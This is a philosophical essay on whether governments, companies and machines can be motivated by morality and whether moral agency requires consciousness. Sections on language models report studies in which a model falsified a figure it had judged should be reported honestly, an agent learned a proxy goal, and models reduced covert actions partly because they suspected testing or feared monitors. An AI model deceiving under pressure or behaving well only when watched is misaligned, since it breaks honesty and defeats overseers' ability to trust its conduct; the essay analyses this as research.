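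To avoid this, Applbaum requires a government's decisions to be logically consistent, arithmetically correct and even grammatical. A government can't coherently intend a budget that doesn't add up. Legislators must also explain their reasons to one another and to other citizens, and answer good-faith objections.

A state can gain external freedom after it adopts its constitution. American officials drafted most of Japan's 1947 constitution during the occupation, when the Japanese government couldn't freely choose its own ends. The occupation ended in 1952, and Japan kept the constitution for decades although it could have amended it. By then it would have been odd to say that, because foreigners wrote the constitution's principles, they weren't Japan's own.

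Lampert accepts that governments can be rational agents but argues that any group agent must be a wanton. He relies on Pettit's remark that a group's beliefs are on-off judgments and its desires on-off intentions. Members may propose aims, but an aim belongs to the group only once the group adopts it as an intention. Lampert infers that a group can change its mind but can never want to have a different intention from the one it has. Legislators reflect on their reasons, but in his view this reflection is theirs and not the government's.

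The inference is too quick, because a group can adopt two intentions that conflict. Suppose a constitution forbids the government to make laws out of hostility to a religion, and parliament passes such a law in a panic. Until a court strikes it down, the government is committed both to enforcing the law and to not being moved by such hostility. Its position is close to that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The higher commitment is also more than the judges' own attitude, since a judge who shares the hostility may still have to strike down the law.

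Lampert could answer that the constitution only ranks one commitment above another, as a program might. For Frankfurt, a person ranks her desires, but she also takes sides between them and cares which one wins. The court's ruling shows which commitment has priority, but the government could follow it without caring about the outcome.

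## Being motivated by morality

A government that enforces a court's ruling without caring about the outcome is a little like a shopkeeper Immanuel Kant described in 1785. The shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper did what duty required but that his act had no *moral worth*, meaning it earned him no moral credit. If he could make more money by cheating the child, nothing in his motives would stop him.

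It is less obvious which motive he should have had instead, and whether someone who never had it could still be a full moral agent.

### Duty, concern and kindly feeling

Suppose three shopkeepers charge children fairly: Ruth because it is her duty, Omar because overcharging would exploit someone who can't check the price, and Lena because she is fond of children. Kant would have given moral credit only to Ruth. As Arpaly notes in *Moral Worth*, Kant thought some other motives deserved "praise and encouragement, but not esteem", and that we ought to cultivate compassion because it often leads people to do the right thing.

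Kantians distrust kind feelings partly because having them is a matter of luck. Haksar recalls Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that G. E. Moore's innocence might be lovable but earned him no credit, since Moore had never had to fight for it. Lena's fondness for children may be similar. But Haksar also considers relatives who badly want to run from a burning house and resist the temptation because they love you. They have struggled as hard as any dutiful person, so it seems harsh to deny them credit.

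The motive of duty has critics too. Crisp (1998), in *Virtue ethics*, retells Michael Stocker's story of a patient who thanks a friend for visiting. The friend replies that it was nothing, since morality obviously required it. Most patients would be disappointed. Lawrence Blum and other virtue ethicists prefer an ideal in which moral agents can act directly from emotional concern for others. Still, a sense of duty may get the friend to the hospital on an evening when she is exhausted and would rather stay at home.

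Omar's motive is easy to confuse with Lena's. Arpaly thinks people often wrongly equate direct concern with emotion. People who are tired or depressed can go on caring about others without feeling much, and a man can care about morality even while he is asleep. Some neuroscience supports this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Schroeder and colleagues argue that the brain's emotional system is closely linked to the system behind voluntary action but distinct from it, which is a difficulty for the view that moral motivation must come from emotion. The distinction matters for companies and machines because kindly feeling is the motive they seem least likely to have, though some philosophers think any real motive must be felt.

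### De dicto and de re

Philosophers describe the difference between Ruth and Omar as one between caring about morality *de dicto* and caring about it *de re*. Someone who cares *de dicto* wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who cares *de re* wants the things that in fact make acts right, such as people's wellbeing or freedom, and needn't think of them as "right".

Arpaly has a test for telling de dicto moral concern from de re moral concern. Diana cares about morality only de dicto and Deirdre only de re, and both have always behaved well. Then a clever teacher convinces them that morality requires something they have so far rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses, even though she now believes morality requires it.

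Michael Smith argued in 1994 that pure de dicto concern is "a fetish or moral vice". On his view, good people care about justice and about their children for their own sake, not because of a single wish to do whatever is right. Other philosophers replied that the two kinds of concern can coexist. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir suggests that someone may first help a stranger because she wants to be moral, and that her desire to help may later motivate her by itself. This seems right. Smith's objection also leaves out that de dicto concern can prompt people to ask whether they are neglecting anyone. A mother who cares only about her own children's welfare has little else to make her ask whether she is neglecting other people's.

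On Arpaly's reading, Huckleberry Finn is a de re case. He acts against his own moral judgment because he has gradually discovered Jim's humanity, which is a large part of why handing Jim over would be wrong. In her less dramatic example, Ted thinks drinking is immoral and says he isn't much of a moral guy, but he buys his friend Clarissa a drink because she is in a crisis and it will help her talk.

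Many philosophers would like to give credit for both kinds of concern, and Arpaly argues that they can't:

1. A motive that gives acts moral worth is never the motive of a blameworthy act, leaving aside self-deception and mixed motives.
2. People sometimes do wrong purely because they want to do right and are honestly mistaken about what is right.
3. So if wanting to do right gives acts moral worth, an honest belief that one's act is right excuses one from blame.
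4. If believing an act right excuses people from blame, believing an act wrong should deprive them of esteem.
5. In that case Huck and Ted deserve no esteem, and de re concern isn't enough for moral worth.

The fourth step rests on an analogy with factual ignorance. Eve isn't to blame if she gives Sasha poison thinking it is a vitamin pill, and she deserves no esteem if she gives him a vitamin pill thinking it is poison. Arpaly thinks that if moral ignorance excuses people from blame, it must also deprive them of esteem. One could object that Eve, in the second case, doesn't know the fact that makes her act good, while Huck knows that Jim is a person and a friend.

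Whoever is right about esteem, both Diana and Deirdre seem to be moral agents. It would be strange to deny this because Diana always thinks about duty or because Deirdre never does. So if moral agency has a motivational condition, either kind of concern should satisfy it, but Kant's shopkeeper shows neither.

### Judging without caring

*Motivational internalism* is the view that moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it. In the version Bromwich (2013) discusses, if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, I am motivated to do it. This motivation can be weak, and other desires can override it. *Externalists* hold that judgment and motivation usually go together, but only because of something else, such as a widespread human tendency to sympathise.

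Smith defends internalism by asking what happens when people change their minds. Suppose Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic, becomes convinced that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting, and internalists say this is because motivation is part of the moral judgment itself. An externalist can explain the change equally well by supposing that Jones wants to do what is right.

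The dispute often concerns the *amoralist*, who makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them at all. Externalists think such a person is obviously possible, and Bromwich notes that they cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples. Internalists answer that the amoralist isn't really making moral judgments. On their view, he uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, like a criminal who tells the judge he knows he did "wrong" in order to get a shorter sentence.

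That answer doesn't fit some people well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has helped the sick and poor for twenty years, decides she has done enough, and loses all motivation to continue while still judging that she ought to. She seems to mean what she always meant. Some internalists therefore claim only that moral judgment motivates people who are practically rational. Adina Roskies objects that this is trivial if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best. Other internalists say that a judgment counts as moral if related judgments motivate, either the person's own earlier ones or those of her community.

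Suppose a hospital's ethics committee consults a program that gives the correct verdict on every case, but its verdicts never affect what it does. The table shows what each view implies about this program.

| View | Are its verdicts moral judgments? | What the program lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment always motivates | No, it only reports what people call wrong | Moral judgment itself |
| Judgment motivates the practically rational | Possibly, if the program is not practically rational | Practical rationality, and so motivation |
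| Judgment depends on motivation in the community | Yes, if the program belongs to a community that such beliefs move | Motivation |
| Externalism | They can be | Motivation |

On the strictest internalist view, motivation isn't a separate condition of moral agency, because any agent that can morally judge its own conduct is already motivated by those judgments. On this view, a critic who says that machines can't make moral judgments because they don't care shouldn't count the lack of caring as a second defect. Externalists have to either treat motivation as a further requirement or explain why moral agents don't need it.

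Philosophers also disagree about what engineers would have to add to a program that answers moral questions correctly but isn't motivated by the answers. According to the Humean theory of motivation, no belief can move anyone without a desire, so the program could learn every moral truth and still act on none of them. Some of the theory's opponents, including John McDowell, think that a virtuous person's full understanding of a situation is enough to move her. They could say that the program gets the answers right but doesn't fully understand what is at stake.

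### Models that act against their own verdicts

Language models offer something close to a test case. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 248 scenarios with the help of two language models and gave each one to the tested models in two separate calls. In one call, the model judged what a person in the situation should do. In the other, it played that person and chose from the same options. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. If the average were below 30, the hospital would get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3, a small open model, judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

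Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. It did so less often in matching scenarios without the pressure. This looks like weakness of will, but some of the gap between its judgments and its actions may be what we would see in people who had to act before they could think. The model could reason at length before giving a judgment but had to act by replying with a single letter. When the researcher let it think about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgments. The response format can't explain the whole gap, because the scenarios without pressure used the same format.

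The findings don't refute internalism, because an internalist requires only *some* motivation, and OLMo-3 may have been somewhat motivated to choose the honest option even when it chose otherwise. But they show that getting a model to judge well isn't enough to get it to act on its judgments. Meta and the non-profit research institute Ai2 each trained a chat model from the same Llama-3.1 model, and only Meta's version had a gap between judgment and action. It is also unclear what motivated OLMo-3. In some scenarios, obeying a written rule would harm somebody who wasn't present, and deliberation still pushed OLMo-3 towards the rule, whereas Omar would have thought about the absent person.

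Fluent moral language is weak evidence of moral concern. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that, regardless of size, they overwhelmingly justified their choices in terms psychologists associate with the most mature moral reasoners. In some models, the chosen action did not match the justification. The paper proposes that training taught the models the rhetoric of moral maturity without the reasoning behind it, which it calls "moral ventriloquism", though it acknowledges that its evidence is correlational. People also justify one thing and do another, so the mismatch is a reason to distrust a model's moral language but does not prove that the model lacks moral motivation.

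### The egoist and the psychopath

Suppose a shopkeeper is a pure egoist. He understands why cheating a child wrongs her and could explain it to anyone, but he cheats her anyway because he wants the money. He is to blame, and his lack of concern doesn't excuse him, since it is a large part of what we blame him for. So a full moral agent needs at most the capacity to be moved by morality. It need not be moved on any particular occasion, and perhaps need never have been.

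Two cases help test whether full moral agency requires even the capacity to be motivated by morality. Victor has never cared about anyone but could, while Walter couldn't whatever happened to him. Only penalties and rewards motivate Walter. He can charge fairly when an inspector is watching, so he isn't compelled to cheat. But when nobody will ever find out, the wrongness of cheating gives him no motive he could act on. Blaming him then means blaming him for not responding to something that can't affect him. Frankfurt's stories don't avoid this problem, because Black plays no part in what Jones does, whereas Walter's incapacity helps explain why he cheats.

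Some people will still want to blame Walter. He knows what he is doing and chooses it, and if being bad enough were an excuse, the worst people would escape blame. Nailer's account in *Moral Agency* (2022) could support them. Drawing on Arpaly, he argues that *basic* moral agency requires only the ability to act from good or ill will, which involves having desires about other people's mental states. Someone who delighted in other people's fear would presumably qualify even if kindness could never motivate him.

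Nailer tentatively concludes that children reach basic moral agency at around 18 months, but hardly anyone thinks that an 18-month-old is responsible in the way an adult is. He also describes *flexible* moral agency, the ability to guide one's behaviour by moral reasons, justify it and become a better person, which he thinks develops no earlier than about three and a half. Walter might recite a justification, but he couldn't recognise a reason to become better and act on it. The question isn't settled, but the capacity to respond to moral reasons for their own sake does look necessary for *full* agency. This adds less than it first seems to, because an agent that recognises a moral reason and can act on it without an outside incentive is already responsive to moral reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

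Experiments haven't settled whether psychopaths are more like Victor or like Walter. Roskies looked at a different group, patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she reports that they reason about morality at a normal level but often fail to act accordingly, and that their skin doesn't show the usual response to emotionally charged stimuli. She takes this as evidence that they make moral judgments without being motivated by them. Her critics suggest that the patients may lack moral concepts, or may be motivated after all. If people can care without feeling much, the missing skin response is weak evidence that the patients lack motivation.

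Paul Russell compares someone who lacks moral feelings to someone who can't feel fear. The comparison suggests a disadvantage rather than a complete incapacity. A fearless climber can still know that a cliff is dangerous and keep away from the edge because he wants to live, though he may do so less reliably than someone who feels fear. Similarly, a psychopath could refrain from cheating because of what it does to people, if he cared about that at all. A severely depressed person may keep the capacity to be moved by morality even during a month when nothing moves her, just as someone with a broken leg still knows how to dance.

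### Whether a company can care

A company might seem to be like Walter. Milton Friedman wrote that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, and Joel Bakan argued in 2004 that many corporations fit the profile of a psychopath. The heater company would fit that profile if only lawsuits and falling sales could make it order a recall.

Being built for profit doesn't settle whether a company can be motivated by morality. *Corporate Moral Credit* points out that a company can have mixed motives and deserve credit while also caring about profit and competitive advantage. Similarly, a shopkeeper with rent to pay can still refuse to exploit a child. What matters is whether the company could ever treat harm to its customers as a reason in itself to act differently.

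In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue that some companies can be motivated by morality. They grant for the sake of argument that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation. On their account, someone who feels guilty believes that she is to blame for something bad because she showed ill will or too little regard. Her attention stays on what she did. She regrets it, is disposed to apologise, accept rebukes and compensate the victim, and starts to change her ways. At least some of this response is direct rather than calculated to placate people. Indignation is the counterpart directed at others, and it tends to ease when the wrongdoer shows guilt. Björnsson and Hess call a state that functions in the same way a "moral equivalent" of guilt or indignation.

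Their example is Acme, a chemical manufacturer. A competitor, B-Corp, accuses Acme of polluting a river, and there is a public outcry. Acme investigates, and its board votes to accept responsibility. It then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive assessment of the damage so that it can clean up the river. All this could happen even if every member privately thought the accusation was false, since their job is to act on Acme's position. Employees might also become more careful and, without intending to, make carefulness a norm at the company. Later, a fuller investigation shows that B-Corp caused the pollution and tried to shift the blame. Acme then shows the equivalent of indignation by withdrawing its apologies, publishing the evidence and considering harsher and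 harsher retaliation as B-Corp denies everything.

A natural objection is that only a group's members can care about morality. Deborah Tollefsen worries that a company might respond to moral considerations without caring about them, and that employees feeling bad on its behalf isn't the same as the company feeling bad. Björnsson and Hess reply that the caring a moral agent needs consists of three capacities: noticing what matters morally, responding to it for non-strategic reasons, and re-examining one's priorities after failing to respond. They see no further role for feeling. They answer those who think guilt has to hurt by arguing that changing its values puts a company into internal conflict, which disrupts its work and which it wants to avoid.

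Acme isn't the best example of a non-strategic motive, because it acts only after a public outcry. A company that cared only about its reputation would do much the same. The example would be more convincing if an Acme engineer found pollution that no outsider could ever trace, and Acme told the neighbours and paid for the damage. Björnsson and Hess can allow for such a case. They point out that a company may adopt a policy of taking responsibility to protect its image and later follow it simply because it is the policy, as people raised to apologise for strategic reasons may come to mean it. *Corporate Sincerity* uses a similar standard to distinguish real concern from reputation washing, on which a company is sincere if the values it expresses guide what it says or does.

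Another difficulty with Acme is that its employees may clean up the river because they want to keep their jobs, so a moral motive at the top seems to depend on self-interested ones below. I doubt that this rules out the company's moral motive, since the cells in Omar's brain don't care about children either. But employees, unlike cells, may look for better offers, so the heater company's recall policy would be more fragile if nobody on the staff believed in it. Björnsson and Hess accept Russell's point that a company's guilt will normally be deeper if its members share it.

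Their conclusion also depends on corporate agency. If a company can have beliefs and intentions of its own, they argue, it can have the equivalents of guilt and indignation too. Anyone who finds corporate guilt absurd must either reject corporate agency altogether or explain why a company can have beliefs and intentions but not guilt.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have an argument against autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on whether morality fits into rules. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, presents it, using such weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because they can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. In more detail, the argument runs roughly like this:

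1. When someone decides whether to kill, it matters why they do it, and not only whether they pick the right target.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines can't have attitudes of that kind.
4. So there is something wrong with letting a machine make the decision, even when it picks the right target.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist soldier who obeys the laws of war but is glad of the chance to kill people he hates. Most of us would rather the army didn't send him to fight. They don't conclude that autonomous weapons are always wrong, since the objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

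But unlike the racist, who has a bad reason, the weapon has no reason at all. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Purves and his co-authors could make a better comparison with a soldier who feels no hatred but isn't moved by the moral importance of what he is doing. Sending an army of such soldiers would be disturbing even if they never shot a civilian.

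Their argument has the odd implication that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They accept this, though they agree that the ordinary landmine is worse in other respects. But the example raises a problem for their third premise. It is hard to see how a landmine could choose without beliefs or other attitudes, and if it does choose, it may have the sort of attitudes they say no machine can have.

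Functionalists reject the third premise. On their view, treating a civilian's presence as a reason not to fire means being in a state that the civilian's presence normally produces, that counts against firing in deliberation, and that can prevent firing. This definition doesn't require neurons. Simpson also thinks the argument fails as an objection in principle. Purves and his co-authors could answer that no functional state amounts to really taking something as a reason, but then they would have to give the explanation that Björnsson and Hess demand from critics of corporate guilt. None of this shows that any existing weapon acts for reasons, and a missile guided by a heat sensor surely doesn't.

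### What a trained model is after

Engineers who say that a model "wants" reward may be conflating three things. A *training signal* is the score that strengthens or weakens a system's behaviour during training. A *trained disposition* is a tendency the system acquires through that training. A *goal held for its own sake* is something the system pursues across varied circumstances and not as a means to anything else.

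Even in a simple game, an agent can learn a disposition that differs from what its training rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, and an observer would have noticed nothing wrong until somebody moved the coin. Similarly, a care robot that earned high ratings for kindness might end up caring about the residents, caring about ratings, or just speaking softly.

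Semler argues that the way companies train chatbots shows they don't act for moral reasons. People rank different answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that would rank highly. When it declines to write something sexist, she says, it acts at most *in accordance with* moral reasons, because it is tracking what people prefer and would have given sexist answers if people had preferred them.

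This inference is too quick, because Semler's point concerns only where the chatbot's disposition came from. If Omar's parents had praised him for swindling people, he might have grown up to be a swindler, but it doesn't follow that he is honest today in order to please his parents. To find out what the chatbot is after now, we would have to see what it did when it learned that the raters had come to prefer sexist answers. If it switched to sexist answers, it was probably after their approval, and if it didn't, that would be some evidence of a different aim, or only of a habit. Højmark and colleagues use a similar method, measuring reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs.

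Good conduct alone can't show whether an agent is motivated by morality. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, the kind a model might take if it were secretly pursuing its own aims. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models also became more likely to mention that they might be in a test, with o4-mini doing so in 5.5% of cases, up from 0.9%. When the researchers added or removed remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" in the models' reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed. So part of the improvement probably came from the models suspecting that they were being tested.

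That part of the good behaviour is like the shopkeeper's honesty. The rest is harder to interpret, because most of it came without any mention of a test, and a model can take account of a test without mentioning it. In 2026 OpenAI described a broader category of reasoning it calls *metagaming*, which includes a model's deciding to follow instructions because a monitor might catch it if it didn't. Such reasoning is good evidence of a strategic motive when it appears and shapes what the model does. Its absence is much weaker evidence of a moral motive, because a model that had merely acquired a habit of behaving well would have no need to think about monitors either.

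## Whether consciousness is a further condition

Suppose engineers could show that a model refuses to deceive patients because deceiving them is wrong, not from habit or fear of being caught. Many philosophers would still deny that it was a moral agent, because it feels nothing. Himma thinks all his conditions for moral agency presuppose consciousness, though he doesn't list it as one of them. Semler thinks none of her conditions presuppose it.

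### Two kinds of consciousness

A being is *phenomenally* conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Feeling the pain of a burn and tasting coffee are examples. A mental state is *access* conscious if its content is available to the rest of the mind for reasoning, memory and speech. When a nurse remembers that a patient is allergic to penicillin and asks for a different drug, her memory is access conscious, whether or not remembering feels like anything.

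The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness. Semler considers access consciousness plainly necessary, since a nurse couldn't act on her knowledge of a patient's allergy if it never reached her decisions. A machine could plausibly have access consciousness. For example, a care robot could store a resident's refusal where its planning and speech programs can both use it. Neil Levy holds that only access consciousness matters for moral responsibility. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019), Madva disagrees on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds.

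Some philosophers require *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, which is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) mentions a "philosophical Vulcan" that has conscious experiences, none of them pleasant or unpleasant, and so would be phenomenally conscious but not sentient.

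### Why a moral agent might have to feel

Himma argues, in a passage quoted by Gudmunsen, that "the very concept of deliberation presupposes the capacity for conscious reasoning". This is convincing if conscious reasoning means reasoning with information that the agent can access and report. It is less obvious that the reasoning has to feel like something. Someone may go to bed undecided about a job offer and wake up knowing what to do. Himma could reply that only a being that can also deliberate consciously can do this, but he would need to show that this is true of machines as well as people. Formosa and colleagues allow that a machine that weighs competing principles in many new situations could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness, though they warn that it might only appear to deliberate.

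Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues from feeling itself. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. A *moral zombie* would give to charity, or insult and betray people, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks we can imagine such creatures but can't coherently imagine them as moral agents, and that algorithms are something like them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

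1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, a being must know from experience what pain is.
2. A being that feels nothing can't value anything.
3. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms have neither the understanding nor the reasons of a moral agent.

She imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. In her view, the woman's difficulty is an instruction to the robot rather than a *reason*, because the robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them.

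Acting for a reason does differ from following an instruction, but the difference may not depend on feeling. Suppose the woman explains that her physiotherapist has told her to carry weights. A robot that was just following an instruction to carry heavy bags would still reach for hers. A robot that had offered in order to help her would leave the bag with her, and might walk beside her in case she got tired. The second robot's behaviour depends on what is good for the woman, so it is doing more than obeying an instruction. Véliz could still insist that nothing *matters* to either robot.

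Intuitions about zombies don't settle the question either. Gudmunsen objects that people who think zombies can't be moral agents are already assuming that moral agency requires consciousness. He compares them to someone who believes that fire requires phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. If told that only one of two fireplaces contained phlogiston, she would say that only that one could hold a fire, but her answer wouldn't be evidence for her theory. Semler, by contrast, sees no reason to deny that a zombie is responsible if it harms someone, explains why that was wrong and offers compensation, but her intuition may also reflect her theory.

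Kantians may require consciousness because they think moral agents must be able to struggle against temptation. If the care robot assigns a larger number to respecting a refusal than to finishing its round on time, it doesn't seem to resist anything when it stops. But Kantians also hold that duty should move us whatever we feel, so they need to explain why the struggle must be felt. *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) argues that firms can meet three increasingly demanding accounts of Kantian agency without consciousness: they can act on principles that everyone could adopt, give such principles to themselves and act out of respect for the moral law, and draw on the insights of empathy as far as necessary. A firm that withdrew a profitable product on principle, despite strong internal pressure to keep selling it, would have overcome that pressure even if the firm itself felt nothing.

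Himma also argues that a thing that isn't conscious can't be accountable, because it is "conceptually impossible to reward or punish something that is not conscious". Praise certainly can't please a robot that isn't conscious, but Semler distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible. A man who poisons his business partner and dies in his sleep that night is to blame for the murder, although he will never feel anyone's anger. His case shows that someone can deserve blame that will never hurt him. It doesn't prove that a being without any feelings could be to blame, because he could feel things when he committed the murder. Some theories of responsibility, including Strawson's, give emotions a central place, and Semler accepts that her argument won't persuade their supporters.

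### Semler's reply, capacity by capacity

Semler considers whether an agent could have each of the four capacities on her list without consciousness. She wants to show that a being with no experiences at all could have each one. People sometimes use a capacity unconsciously, as drivers do when they brake without noticing, but that is not enough to show this.

Semler begins with action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and acts on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to believe it. Thea can want a marker for the whiteboard, and Ambre can intend to raise her arm, without any special feeling. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects.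 A critic could say that Kaitlyn's belief counts as one only because she could bring it to mind consciously, but the leading theories of belief don't require this, whether they define beliefs by internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or causes and effects.

Moral concepts include the concept of pain, which seems harder to have without consciousness. Semler distinguishes knowing what pain feels like from the concept we apply to other people's pain, which includes knowing that they want it to stop, that it affects what they do and that causing it is bad. She thinks having this second concept is enough for an agent to know its obligations. Rodogno disagrees, comparing the concept of wrongness to the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that detects light frequencies could identify red things, but he thinks she couldn't fully grasp how colours affect people's moods, and that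 someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler answers that the blind woman still has the concept of red, and that she could learn that blue calms people and guess that red might suggest anger because fire and blood are red.

Feelings often help people respond to moral reasons quickly, but they can also mislead, as when fear makes a soldier shoot too soon. Semler thinks it doesn't matter whether an agent learns of someone's pain through feeling or in some other way. Véliz objects that moral agents must "feel the pull" of reasons. Semler replies that if we found out someone had made a series of sensitive moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

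The weakest step in Semler's argument concerns moral understanding. She points out that none of the six abilities in Hills's account requires experience. She also thinks *cognitive* empathy (working out what others feel) can support moral understanding without *affective* empathy (sharing their feelings). People often understand things they haven't been through. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally. Cillian may understand disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, but he already understood it well enough to avoid being disloyal himself. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it is wrong to cause it.

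All these people have felt something, however. Véliz requires moral agents to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, not to have felt every kind of pain. She could say that this sense allows us to think about refugees and octopuses. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but she challenges her opponents to explain why knowing *that* pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt some pain would help an agent understand morality more broadly.

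Véliz could begin to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids stairs, and a nursing-home resident avoids a spoon that is too hot. A being that thought of pain only as a state that things try to avoid would have no reason to take the resident's behaviour more seriously than the vacuum cleaner's. People could tell it that only the resident feels anything and that this matters, but it would just be taking their word for it, like a trainee who avoids stretched charts because her supervisor told her to.

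It is harder to explain why a being that had never felt pain would fail to understand the rest of morality. Showing the patient the stretched chart wrongs her by misleading her, even if she never suffers as a result. A being without feelings might understand that as well as we do. If so, its lack of experience would leave a gap in its moral understanding, but it might still be accountable for lying.

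Véliz also thinks that feeling is what motivates us. We imagine the pleasure or pain we might cause, and this moves us to act. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, so at least some moral acts must have another motive. This shows that people can aim at something other than their own feelings, but not that a being without feelings could have aims. Semler's better reply is that a nonconscious agent could simply want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires of this kind than selfish ones, since it wouldn't enjoy satisfying the selfish ones. But this works only if a being that feels nothing can have desires, so her answer about motivation depends on her earlier argument about action.

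### The argument from companies

Robots with all four capacities are imaginary, but companies exist. Semler counts them as existing moral agents without consciousness, which suggests a short argument:

1. Some companies are full moral agents.
2. No company is conscious.
3. So a full moral agent need not be conscious.

Someone can accept this argument and still think that a moral agent must either be conscious or have conscious members, as companies do. The heater company meets this requirement and the care robot doesn't. Semler's main case against the consciousness requirement therefore doesn't rely on companies.

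Defenders of this modified requirement need to say what the members' experiences contribute. Perhaps an engineer who reads about a house fire can imagine being burned, and this helps the company grasp the danger. But if her experience only supplies information, residents and nurses could give the robot similar information. Or suppose the company gradually replaces its staff with programs that make the same judgments for the same reasons, until the last human director retires. Anyone who thinks the company then stops being a moral agent must explain what it has lost, since its procedures work as before. The obvious answer is that nobody in the company can feel anything any more, but the two sides disagree about whether that matters.

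Opponents can also reverse the argument. If every full moral agent must be conscious, and no company is conscious, then no company is a full moral agent. Which argument we should accept depends on whether we are more confident that some companies are full moral agents or that all full moral agents are conscious. People who think a company can act, follow its own policies and have the functional equivalent of guilt can argue that it is a moral agent without appealing to consciousness. But their argument assumes that functioning in the right way is enough, which Himma and Véliz deny, so the example of companies is unlikely to persuade them.

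### The epistemic challenge

Some philosophers reject the consciousness requirement because they think nobody could tell whether another being met it. Gudmunsen calls this the *epistemic challenge* and sets out the usual version roughly like this:

1. We don't know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If we don't know this, our judgments about who is a moral agent can't depend on who is conscious.
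3. If our judgments can't depend on who is conscious, consciousness isn't a condition of moral agency.
4. So consciousness isn't a condition of moral agency.

Gudmunsen thinks this version of the challenge fails because we do know that other people are conscious. They are like us in their bodies, behaviour and evolutionary history, and it would be very strange if only one of us had experiences. He therefore limits the challenge to non-humans. Experts disagree, for example, about whether fish feel pain. *Star Trek* viewers readily assume that the alien Worf is conscious, but Gudmunsen points out that Worf is played by a human in facial prosthetics. He thinks viewers are much less sure whether a cloud of gas is conscious.

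There may be no fact about whether some beings are conscious. David Papineau and Peter Carruthers argue that our word "conscious" could refer equally well to certain brain states or to the functions those states perform, since humans have both. On their view, a being with the functions but not the brain states would be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. Gudmunsen treats this theory as extra support for his challenge for anyone who accepts it, but he does not rely on it.

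Himma replies that if moral agency requires consciousness and we can't tell whether a machine is conscious, then we aren't justified in calling the machine a moral agent, but it doesn't follow that the requirement is wrong. Gudmunsen answers by imagining a planet where half the water-like liquid is H₂O and half is another substance, XYZ, and nobody can ever tell them apart. It would be odd to say that the inhabitants are wrong half the time when they call something water. Their word covers both substances. In the same way, he thinks, our concept of moral agency can't depend on something we could never detect. He adds that people and non-humans are equal candidates for moral agency, so adopting a condition that we can check only in people would be unjustifiably human-centred.

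The comparison with water doesn't work well, because the inhabitants have no way to single out H₂O, whereas we know consciousness from our own case and, as Gudmunsen accepts, can recognise it in one another. His argument would also support conclusions we should reject. Suppose we can never find out whether crabs are in pain. Crabs and people are both candidates for being in pain, but we shouldn't conclude that a crab could be in pain without feeling anything. The challenge does show that requiring consciousness creates a practical problem, because a machine might meet every other condition and we still wouldn't know whether it was to blame for what it did.

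### Roles that may require consciousness

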